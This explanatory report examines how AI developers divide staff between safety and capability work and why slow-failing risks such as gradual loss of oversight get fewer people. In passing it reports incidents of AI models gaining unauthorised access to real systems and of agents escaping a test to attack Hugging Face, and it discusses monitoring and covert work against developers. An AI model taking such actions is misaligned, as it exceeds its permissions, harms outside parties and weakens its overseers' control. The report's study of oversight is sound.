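# How AI developers divide staff between safety and capability work, and why risks that fail slowly get fewer people

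## Safety work, capability work and risks that fail slowly

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large general-purpose models and sell access to them. Some of their employees make the models more capable, others look for risks from the models and try to reduce them, and every round of hiring shifts the balance between the two groups. A developer with money for ten new posts could give them all to a product launch, or to a team that watches for a gradual loss of oversight, meaning a slow decline in the staff's ability to check and correct what the company's models do. Understaffing the launch would delay it, and the whole company would know within weeks, whereas understaffing the oversight team would probably have no effect that quarter and perhaps no visible effect for years.

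The oversight team's daily work would be fairly ordinary. Developers now hand much of their own research to AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists what one could track as that happens: how human researchers divide their hours, which actions an AI system may take without a person's approval, and the gap between how much oversight the work needs and how much people achieve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a further proposal, from Chan and colleagues, under which a company goes back over its defects and records how much human and machine review each one had and how long it took to find. Somebody has to collect and read all this. According to the same paper, none of the metrics that developers have reported so far measures whether staff understand the automated research.

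Some writers see this workplace problem as the near-term part of a much larger one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that even incremental gains in AI capability could make people lose their influence over the economy and the state, without any AI system seeking power, because machines would become the more competitive choice in almost every role. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until one critical event triggers a catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they tend to assume uninterrupted technical progress. A company with ten posts to fill does not need to settle that dispute, because its staff could lose track of its own models under much weaker assumptions.

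### The two kinds of work

Safety staff are people whose main job is to find, reduce or check the risks of a developer's AI systems. Alignment researchers look for training methods that make a model act as its developers intend. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to find out why it produces its outputs. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities test whether a model could, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. Safeguards teams build the filters and account checks that keep users from misusing a released model. Security staff protect the models and the machines that hold them from theft and tampering. Incident responders contain failures and work out what caused them. Governance staff write the company's rules on training and release and check that the other teams follow them.

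Capability staff are people whose main job is to make models more capable or turn them into products. Pretraining teams build the base model by training it to predict large amounts of text and other data. Reinforcement learning teams train it further by rewarding success at tasks. Infrastructure engineers build and run the clusters of chips used for training. Product teams turn the result into applications and services for customers. Sales and administrative staff belong to neither the safety nor the capability group, and a careful count lists them separately.

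Some staff are hard to classify under these definitions. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* groups the company's priorities under security, safeguards, alignment and policy, where policy means laying out for governments a workable way to manage AI risk. An outside observer could reasonably count the policy staff as safety staff or leave them out. A staff transfer in 2026 is also hard to classify. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed incidents in which the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and around that time Anthropic said it had moved about 150 product engineers to other work. Fortune (2026) reported that they moved to security, from April onwards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) listed the security, reliability and privacy teams. In most companies,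 reliability engineers keep the service running. The transfer therefore adds about 150 people to the safety staff by Fortune's description, but a smaller, unknown number by Axios' description.

Part-time work also makes safety staff harder to count. The usual remedy is to count full-time equivalents (FTE), so that a researcher who spends two days of a five-day week on dangerous-capability evaluations counts as 0.4 FTE of safety work. This requires knowing how researchers divide their time, which outsiders generally do not.

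A staffing ratio is the number of staff in a named control function divided by a named total, with both counted on the same date. An imaginary developer with 60 safety FTE in a total of 1,200 has a ratio of 5%. If it adds ten posts to its oversight team, the ratio rises to 70 in 1,210, or 5.8%. If it adds them to a launch instead, the ratio falls to just under 5%. If the total includes only the company's 600 technical staff, leaving out sales and administration, the original 60 make up 10%. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people who work on making AI safe might all fit on one flight across the Atlantic. Olson based this on a rough estimate of how the companies are staffed, and any such estimate depends on a similar choice about which jobs to include.

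### Delay, diffuseness and attribution

A risk is fast-failing if the effects of neglecting it appear soon and are obvious. It is slow-failing if the effects appear only after a long delay, if the harm is spread over many people, or if the harm is hard to trace to a decision. Any one of these properties is enough, so "slow" is a loose term that includes some risks that cause harm quickly. The terms also don't indicate how serious a risk is, since a fast-failing risk can ruin a company and a slow-failing one can turn out to be trivial.

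In Anthropic's incidents, delay was more or less the only difficulty. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, noted in a letter to the company that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. OpenAI made a similar failure public on July 21, and two days later Anthropic started to check the transcripts of its own evaluations. It later acknowledged that testing before release had given no hint of the problem. Once it reviewed the transcripts, however, it could count the incidents (it reported three) and trace the models' internet access to a misconfigured test environment at an outside firm.

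Diffuseness concerns who bears the harm. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) observes that most risk management was developed to protect a particular person or company, whereas some of the worst AI risks fall on society at large. If a terrorist uses a model to develop a weapon, most of the harm falls on people other than the developer. The same is true of pollution, so the article recommends borrowing methods from environmental risk assessment.

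Attribution fails when nobody can connect the harm with a choice someone made. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a relevant recital from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of measures by which developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the recital, information about the lead-up to a serious incident is often scattered, and some of it may have disappeared by the time the developer becomes aware of the incident, so developers should keep records before anything goes wrong. This is sensible, but it assumes that an incident eventually occurs, and a loss that builds up over two years of small decisions may not lead to one.

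Four examples show how the properties combine. The entries are rough judgements, and a particular case could differ.

| Example | When neglect shows | Who bears the harm | Can anyone trace it to a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service outage | Within minutes | The developer and its customers | Usually, often to a single change in the software |
| Stolen model | Anywhere from hours to never | The developer, then whoever the thief uses the model against | The break-in perhaps; the later misuse seldom |
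| Weak money-laundering checks | After years | Victims of the crimes behind the money | Rarely by a victim; sometimes by an investigator with the bank's records |
| Loss of readable reasoning in a model | Over several generations of models | Anyone who depends on people being able to check the model | With difficulty, because many training choices contribute |

Model theft is hard to classify as a fast or slow failure. A thief copies the file and leaves the original in place, so the developer's service runs exactly as before. The failure is fast if the thief boasts about the copy or sells it, but slow by every measure if the thief keeps quiet. The Code, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, therefore asks developers to keep up their protection until they publish the model's parameters or securely delete them.

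A bank's checks for customers moving criminal money can stay weak for years while the bank keeps earning, as happened at TD Bank before it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2024. The harm in such cases is late and diffuse, but an investigator can sometimes reconstruct who declined to pay for what.

The last row concerns the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. A monitor can search that text for signs of a dangerous plan, provided that a person can follow it and that it contains the reasoning the model needed. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls these two conditions legibility and coverage. Either could decline gradually, and even a developer that tracks the decline may not find the cause. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) allows for cases in which several indicators worsen together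 and nobody can isolate the cause.

### The three lines of defence

Banks and many other firms divide risk management into three lines of defence, a model that regulators widely adopted after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this model to AI developers. The first line is the people who make and sell the product, from research leads and product managers up to the executive in charge of research or technology. They are responsible for managing its risks. The second line, typically a risk management team together with legal and compliance staff, provides expertise and monitors and challenges how the first line handles risk. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board.

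The definitions come from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). Its earlier position paper treats the lines as roles and allows one team, or even one person, to hold both first-line and second-line roles. The IIA replaced that paper on July 8, 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*), but the core structure is unchanged, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

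A developer's safety staff mostly do not correspond to a bank's second line. Schuett places a legal team in the first line if it is itself responsible for compliance, and in the second if it only writes opinions and has no power to make decisions. By the same test, an alignment researcher who shapes how a model trains is in the first line, while an evaluator who reports on another team's model is in the second. Schuett adds that technical safety, ethics and governance teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and he advises against giving them second-line duties. Ordinary companies also mix the lines. In a survey by the IIA, roughly 32% of internal audit leaders had at least some involvement in second-line work.

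The three lines model could help with slow-failing risks because it forces a company to write down who covers what. Schuett thinks gaps in coverage can arise when no one is responsible for a given risk, and he gives a possible blind spot for diffuse risks as an example. The ten posts could fall into such a gap if the research teams assumed that the risk team was watching for loss of oversight, while the risk team assumed that the research teams were. It is unclear whether the model would close this gap. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation used the model, but Schuett could find no good study of whether it reduces risk. He also reports the complaint that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it.

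### Staff and authority

A large second line may still lack the power to stop a launch. According to the IIA's paper, second-line staff provide support, monitoring and challenge, but are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines. Internal audit is more independent, but in exchange it makes no management decisions. Executives and the board therefore keep the power to halt a launch unless they delegate some of it by an explicit rule. One manager whose approval is required for a release may matter more than thirty evaluators who can write a memo. The Chartered IIA's *The three lines of defence* similarly argues that resources matter for auditors, but that putting the function in the wrong place in the company can fatally undermine its ability to help the board challenge management.

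Authority can also come from an automatic rule. Fortune reported that OpenAI brought in monitoring tools that alert its safety and security teams to worrying model activity and pause that activity if nobody resolves the alert within 30 minutes. Such a rule gives a small team real power because the activity stops by default. It still needs people on duty who can tell false alarms from real ones, and an event to trigger it. A team watching for a gradual loss of oversight has no such event. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that developers have not proposed thresholds at which their published oversight metrics would trigger limits, so the ten new employees could show that understanding had fallen by half and still have no rule to apply.

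Signatories to the EU's Code commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to proceed with a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose the acceptable level themselves, but that they have to choose it in advance and so cannot relax it when a release is near. How much this protects against a slow-failing risk depends on whether the developer wrote a criterion for that risk.

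### People, money and computing

Under the Code, developers should also give the people who manage risk the resources to do it. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists these as human, financial and computational resources, along with access to information. They are not freely interchangeable. People supply judgement, though a new researcher may need months before theirs is useful. Money pays for salaries and also for outside auditors and contractors, who appear on no staff list. Access to the developer's chips determines which experiments people can run. For example, a team that wants to know whether a change in training makes a model's reasoning harder to read has to train models both ways and compare them. Without an allocation of chips, even a team of ten researchers can only read and debate other people's results.

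A staffing ratio counts the most experienced researcher the same as a new recruit, and it does not change if the company doubles the oversight team's computing power or takes it all away. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* therefore proposes recording the seniority of a developer's researchers and the spread of their performance as well as their number, with salaries or computing budgets as possible estimates. It also suggests tracking the ratio of capital to labour, since a rise could mean that machines are taking over the research.

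AI can also take on some safety research. Anthropic has had Claude devise methods for correcting alignment failures. The results were encouraging, though the company calls the failures narrow compared with those in production. Such work uses computing power but adds no staff, so a developer could do more safety research even as its ratio of safety to capability staff falls. The developer could also end up with fewer people who understand the research as its output grows.

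## How an AI developer decides who works on what

AI developers publish little about how they divide new positions among their teams. Outsiders learn about it from job postings, memos that reach the press and the accounts of people who resign. Large companies tend to plan in a set order, and AI developers probably do the same: leaders set goals, teams request positions and computing power, someone ranks the requests, recruiters fill the positions, and managers move people between teams until the next round. There is some public evidence about most of these steps, but their order is an inference.

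### Goals, requests and rankings

As OpenAI prepared to go public, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. The company also shut down Sora, its video generation app. An instruction like this affects future requests, because a team outside the core business must first argue that its work belongs in the plan.

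Product leaders can use revenue to argue for their preferred goals. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's annual revenue had grown from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026, much of it after the release of GPT-5.6 five weeks earlier. Few safety results arrive that fast. A safety leader can point to written commitments such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company assesses severe risks from its models. The leader can work out roughly how many testers the company needs to run a particular test before every launch, but it is much harder to work out how many people a promise of human oversight requires. Companies may also weaken their commitments. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT, and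 Tech Brew (2026) reported her worry that the company would soon drop its pledges about advertisements.

Teams then ask for people and computing. Anthropic has advertised jobs for experts on catastrophic harms that pay in the mid-to-high $200,000s, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). Computing adds substantially to the cost of each researcher. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that OpenAI's researchers each use around $600 of AI tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) per day, or $150,000 over 250 working days. Experiments on the company's own chips are a separate and far larger expense. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

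A product team asking for ten more engineers can show a list of waiting customers and a launch date that will slip without the engineers. A safety team can show a backlog of evaluations, some near misses, and research results that raise new worries. Somebody has to assemble this evidence, and for a product team the sales staff produce much of it in their normal work. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in the autumn of 2026, said he could have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, which draws on Business Insider, reports that he said current projects left him and his colleagues very little time to do so. If this is typical, the safety teams that most need people also have the least time to make the case for them.

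How developers rank the requests is unknown. Suppose a company has ten posts to give, which cost $2.7 million a year in pay. The product manager says ten more people would bring a launch forward by a month and earn $20 million, and can show what the previous launch earned. The safety manager says ten more people would cut the chance of a $10 billion loss by 0.2 percentage points, which is also worth $20 million. But nobody can measure a change of 0.2 points. If the plausible range runs from zero to one point, the safety posts are worth anything from nothing to $100 million. A committee that distrusts uncertain figures will choose the launch, even though the middle of the safety range is $50 million.

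A safety team's request for staff does better when a release depends on its work. Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of OpenAI's most advanced models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. If a model can't be released without its safety report and the tests behind it, a missing evaluator delays revenue, and the safety manager can argue for staff on the same grounds as a product manager. This probably pulls safety staff towards work on the next launch. A team that watches for a gradual loss of oversight can't make that argument, because no launch depends on its findings.

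### What the job postings show

Recruitment is the best-documented step because developers advertise their open roles. Denain and Hutcheson, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, categorised the roles open at leading developers in early March 2026 and compared them with those open a year earlier (*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, 2026). The largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI was "go-to-market", which covers sales and related work.

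| Share of open roles | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Part of it that helps customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | not given | 12% | not given | 7% |

Technical staff who help customers use the models account for six points of the rise at each company, a little under half of it at Anthropic and more than half at OpenAI. Their work brings in the revenue that product leaders later cite. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development made up 3% of its list, which implies roughly 700 openings in total, with about 200 in go-to-market and 50 in research.

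Denain and Hutcheson give no separate share for safety. Their research category presumably includes both people who make models more capable and people who study the dangers. Some of the openings they describe are clearly for capability work, such as Anthropic's posts for building the simulated environments used for reinforcement learning. Security and policy posts may fall under other categories. The 12% and 7% are therefore poor estimates of safety hiring and could be too high or too low.

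The analysis includes the caveat that job postings show which roles a company wants to fill, not who already works there. One listing might lead to one hire, ten, or none. A type of role can also make up a smaller share of postings even as the number of postings for it rises, if the company is advertising many more jobs than before.

Over time, though, hiring changes the share of staff who work on safety. Suppose the imaginary developer with 60 safety FTE among 1,200 people (5%) doubles in size, and 2% of the new people work on safety. It then has 84 safety FTE among 2,400 people, or 3.5%. Because the safety group has grown by 40%, everyone involved can truthfully say that the company is investing in safety.

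Epoch AI archives job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI daily, and last updated the archive on or after November 25, 2026. Its public listing gives no shares newer than those in the March analysis. The March figures predate the summer when several developers disclosed that their models had broken out of tests, so they can't show whether those events changed hiring.

Safety staff are easier to recruit when a profession already deals with the harm. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that its job titles name the exact harm because this is necessary to find the right candidates. A company worried about chemical weapons can advertise for a chemical weapons expert, but it is less obvious what expertise to ask for when the risk is a gradual loss of oversight. In an essay on his resignation, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Robinson wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he never, as far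 as he knew, met a colleague who had experience of making aircraft fly safely, running nuclear reactors or keeping the financial system stable. People from those fields have spent careers on failures that build up slowly, and a developer could hire them without waiting for a new speciality to develop.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

Managers can also change who works on a risk without hiring anyone. OpenAI has done this repeatedly since it closed its Superalignment team in 2024. When Miles Brundage resigned that October, the company broke up the AGI Readiness team he led, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most work). In February 2026 it dissolved Mission Alignment, which focused on the company's stated mission of benefiting humanity. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* describes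 these closures as steps in dismantling the company's research on long-term risk. That description fits Superalignment better than Mission Alignment, but both later teams did work on questions that weren't tied to a launch date.

The change of July 2026 was larger. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays reporting by Wired, Chen said that the company was training models much faster and releasing them closer together, which had made safety work harder to coordinate. He also wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches. Glaese had been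 head of alignment, so the safety teams did not pass to someone from the product side. But *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) points out that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could pose severe or catastrophic risks. The newspaper said the team had ended in late July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its duties in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Engadget reported that OpenAI had called the change part of a "streamlining process" before its share sale. An OpenAI spokesperson then told ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical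 risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, therefore presents the disbanding as disputed.

The two versions may be closer than they sound. Specialists spread over several areas under one head of safety could still be a team or only what is left of one, depending on whether anyone still has a budget and posts for preparedness as a whole. It is also unclear whether the number of people changed. Engadget wrote of "staff cuts", but ETV Bharat and Adnkronos, working from the same Financial Times report, describe staff or duties moving to other teams. In July the company still had a head of preparedness, as Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February, held the post. According to Adnkronos, he stayed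 at OpenAI after the change and began working on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

OpenAI now has a senior person working on self-improving AI, which counts in its favour on slow-failing risks because this is the area in which staff are most likely to lose track of what their own models are doing. But dividing severe risk into areas makes it easier to miss risks that fall between them. For example, employees might gradually stop understanding the code that AI agents write. This is hardly a biological or cybersecurity problem, and it may not look like self-improvement until late. A central team could at least have asked who was covering it.

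### Separate teams and embedded staff

Chen defends the merger with the usual argument for embedding safety staff in the teams that build models. Someone who joins a project before training starts can change the training data or the rewards, while someone who receives the finished model can only ask for a delay, when a delay is most disruptive. Embedded staff also hear about problems in casual conversation, which partly addresses a complaint Schuett reports, that a second line of defence may see only what the first line chooses to show it.

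The argument for a separate safety team is that its members can disagree with the project without losing their jobs. When safety and research report to the same executive, that person settles conflicts between them, and the chief executive and the board may never hear about them. An evaluator whose manager is also responsible for the model's progress looks more like first-line staff, who manage the risks of their own work, than second-line staff, who oversee that work. The argument against is that a separate team can be ignored, and that a research leader with authority may do more for safety than a powerless critic outside the research team. Both arguments are plausible, and no study has compared the two arrangements at AI developers well enough to settle the question.

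Embedding also makes safety work harder to count. Suppose 30 engineers each spend a fifth of their week on safety. Together they do the work of six full-time staff, but safety is nobody's main job, so a count of safety staff would include none of them. If deadlines then reduce the fifth to a tenth, the developer loses the equivalent of three full-time staff without closing any positions. Making the same cut to a separate safety team of six would mean closing three positions, which the people in them would notice.

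Being separate may not protect a team much from deadlines. Robinson worked in Safety Systems, which had its own name and head, but he still describes a group fully occupied with current projects. The shorter release cycles described in Chen's memo are a likely cause. A team that mainly produces a report on each launch will work to the launch schedule wherever it sits in the organisation.

The better arrangement therefore depends on the risk. If the danger arises within one product or training run, embedded staff can probably deal with it sooner. A risk that fails slowly often doesn't belong to any one project. An engineer embedded in a coding product team may notice that colleagues have stopped reading the code, but the same thing could be happening in eight other teams, and comparing them isn't part of anyone's project. Making that comparison requires at least a few people whose time no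 product manager controls.

### Robinson's essay and the replies

Robinson explained why he left in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. In an NPR interview, published as WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this had worked well for chatbots, but that agents which act in the world need far more rigour and redundancy. He compared the standard he wanted to that of a commercial airport, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash.

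Redundancy takes extra staff, and requests for it rank low against other staffing requests. Suppose one reviewer catches 90 of every 100 faults, and a second, working independently, catches 90% of the rest. The second reviewer reduces the number of missed faults from ten to one, but finds only nine faults to the first one's 90, which looks like a poor use of a salary. A manager who judges reviewers by how many faults they find will be tempted to remove the second, and will see little harm from doing so for most of the year.

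Robinson's other demand was for new science, so that more capable models would make safe choices when nobody is watching. In the interview with Ezra Klein that thezvi quotes, he said of alignment that "we don't know how", and that the problem was neither resources nor effort. His testimony therefore supports hiring experienced safety engineers more than it supports enlarging alignment teams, although someone still has to do the science.

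Readers can fairly question how far to trust one departing employee. Robinson led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and saw a dozen launches from the inside, so he was well placed to describe the pace of work. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes that he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, which makes him a weaker witness on technical matters. Playtech reports that he hired a public relations firm to handle the attention but insisted that the decision to speak was his own. Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until he left in the summer, called him sober and thoughtful and agreed with his central point that AI had not adopted enough safety engineering from other fields. Brundage regretted having helped to spread the idea of iterative deployment, which he thought had come to excuse sloppiness. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" answered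 that iterative deployment had been a massive success because it was how the company would find out whether further scaling was too dangerous.

In its official reply, OpenAI said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that the company was widening its work with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring. OpenAI did pause training more than once in 2026, which partly supports its claim, but this does not address Robinson's complaint about time. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his view that changing the company from within was nearly impossible at the speed it was moving, and a pause that left the launch calendar unchanged would not fix that. The newsletter thezvi argues that even the culture Robinson wants would be inadequate for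 much more capable systems.

### What moves people between planning rounds

An incident can lead a developer to reassign staff faster than a planning round would. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but its test incidents cannot have started the transfer. According to Fortune, the moves began in April 2026, and Anthropic did not discover the incidents until late July. The incidents may still have enlarged the transfer or prompted the company to talk about it.

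Either way, the transfer shows that a developer can find 150 people in a few months when its leaders want to. Reliability engineers mainly prevent outages, which are a clear case of fast failure. Security engineers protect against break-ins and also against model theft that may never be detected. Privacy resembles a slow-failing risk because a leak of personal data spreads harm across many people, who may never learn the cause. So some of the 150 probably work on slow-failing risks. But no one has reported that the transfer added people to the teams that study alignment or check whether staff understand automated research.

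Skills partly explain this. A good product engineer can write access controls within days but might need many months to become useful in interpretability. Evidence also matters. After a break-in, a security manager can identify the weakness the attacker used and say how many engineers are needed to fix it. The lesson for a team concerned with the gradual loss of oversight is vaguer, and by the time the team works it out, the engineers may have gone elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the 150 will stay, since the product teams they left will presumably want their posts back at the next planning round.

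OpenAI's response to its own incident was similar at first. In July 2026 its agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI promised more isolated test environments and significantly more investment in intervening quickly when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Both measures deal with failures that people can see within hours or days.

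On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. He called the attack the predictable result of an internal culture that puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety and accountability, a claim no court has tested. The suit alleges a public nuisance and a breach of consumer protection law, and asks for an order that OpenAI develop and test its models safely, according to *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (Reuters, via Hindustan Times). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major developer had found, and listed its actions since July, including a technical report and a separate independent report.

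OpenAI's planning records would be the best evidence for or against Bonta's claim about priorities, because they would show which positions its safety teams asked for and which they got. The state does not seem to have these records. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If the case forces the release of internal documents, outsiders might see for the first time how a large AI developer ranks requests for staff.

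In the same week, OpenAI named four outside organisations that would work with access to its internal systems. According to ITPro, Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this; METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations; and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Some of this work covers risks that fail slowly, because a model's hidden tendencies can go unnoticed through several releases. The evaluators also don't work for OpenAI, so its product managers can't reassign them before a launch. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord that it and five other companies had signed in September, and such a commitment may keep people on the work for longer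 than the memory of an incident would. However, the accord is voluntary, and none of the four tasks is to assess how well OpenAI's staff still understand the research their agents carry out.

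## What public counts of safety staff and computing show

Developers' planning records are private, and job postings show only whom a company wants to hire, so outsiders have to use other counts to estimate how much of a developer's effort goes into safety. A business intelligence firm has counted people, an outside researcher has counted publications, and in September 2026 Anthropic released figures on its own computing. Most of the results are shares of a total, but the totals and the likely errors differ, so comparing the shares directly can be misleading.

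### The Glass.ai count

Olson's column used a rough estimate from Glass.ai, a London firm that Olson turned to after the developers declined to provide staff figures. According to the full column, which Mint republished, Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. It estimated that the four companies had more than 11,000 staff in total, so the 373 made up about 3.4% of the total. Anthropic employed 119 of them.

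Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for signs that a person did safety-related work. Its broad definition of such work included alignment, security and preventing chatbots from harming users' mental health. It also gave the companies the benefit of the doubt, counting people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff" if they might work on safety. The count includes safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they find. Bounty participants are not employees, and few can be working full time for one developer, so including them is hard to reconcile with the description of the 373. The column doesn't give the number of participants or fellows among the 373.

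A crawl also misses people who leave little trace online. Safety staff are probably harder to identify than their colleagues, which would make the 3.4% ratio too low. A profile that lists someone as "member of technical staff, OpenAI" is enough to add them to the total, but the crawler can connect them with safety only through a paper, an article or a fuller profile. If the crawl missed the same share of every team, the ratio would not change. Including the bug-bounty participants raises the ratio by an unknown amount.

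OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, and all again declined to give their own figures. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive one. xAI did not reply. Anthropic gave the most specific answer. It said the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many people have reducing the risks of advanced AI as their day job, which directly challenges the count, since Glass.ai was looking for those people. Anthropic also said that safety was embedded across its key teams, "not siloed into one function". This is a weaker objection, because a count of full-time safety staff leaves out people who spend only part of their time on safety.

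Olson treats the companies' silence as a sign that safety may matter less to them than they claim. That may be right, but Olson also notes that they are secretive about their training data and methods, and cites a Stanford study suggesting they have become more so. Their silence is therefore weak evidence about how much they value safety. Olson also uses examples of small teams to show how much publicity companies get from small efforts. One person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that guides Anthropic's Claude models, and about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 people did most of the protein-folding work that won a Nobel Prize. But these examples also show that a few people can produce a great deal, so a small share of staff working on safety doesn't by itself prove that little safety work gets done.

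### How far the percentage moves

The ratio varies by a factor of five depending on the assumptions. The first row below removes a fifth of the 373, who are assumed to be outsiders or temporary fellows. Two other rows double the safety count, in case the crawl found only half the relevant people. The last two rows count only technical staff in the total, assumed to be half of all employees. These adjustments are invented, and only the figures in the second row come from Glass.ai.

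| Safety staff | Total staff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 298 (assumed) | 11,000 | 2.7% |
| 373 | 11,000 | 3.4% |
| 746 (assumed) | 11,000 | 6.8% |
| 373 | 5,500 (assumed) | 6.8% |
| 746 (assumed) | 5,500 (assumed) | 13.6% |

Olson's broad claim still holds. Even in the last row, more than six of every seven technical employees work on something other than safety, and the true safety count would have to be over seven times the Glass.ai figure for safety staff to make up half the technical workforce. The exact ratio is much less certain. A difference between 3.4% and a figure for a bank, or for the same companies a year later, could come mainly from how the staff were counted.

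Fast growth also makes a staffing ratio depend on when employees are counted. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), which takes both numbers from the company's share registration. Dividing the 119 by the earlier total gives 12.7%, and by the later one 2.2%. Neither is a proper staffing ratio, because each divides counts from different dates. If the workforce grew steadily, Anthropic had between 3,100 and 4,000 employees when the column appeared, and its ratio was 3.0% to 3.8%, close to the average for the four companies.

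The figure of 119 also went out of date quickly. If the roughly 150 product engineers whom Anthropic transferred from April onwards all counted as safety staff, they would more than double it. But if one of the four companies created ten posts for a team that watches for a gradual loss of oversight, the combined ratio would rise only from 3.39% to 3.48%, a change too small for any web crawl to detect. Even a perfect count would not show whether those ten people worked on a slow-failing risk or on server security, because the 373 safety staff are not broken down by risk.

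### Work that serves both ends

Some work makes a model both safer and more capable, so anyone counting safety staff or computing has to decide how to classify it. The standard example is training a model to follow instructions. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. This makes the model more likely to refuse requests for help with a weapon, and also much better at work customers pay for, such as drafting the email they asked for.

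Suppose the imaginary developer with 60 safety FTE among 1,200 people has another 90 of them working on this training. The safety ratio is 5% if those 90 count as capability staff, 12.5% if they count as safety staff, and 8.75% if half of their time goes to each side. The work is the same in all three cases, so a developer that wants to look careful can report 12.5% and a critic can report 5% without either saying anything false.

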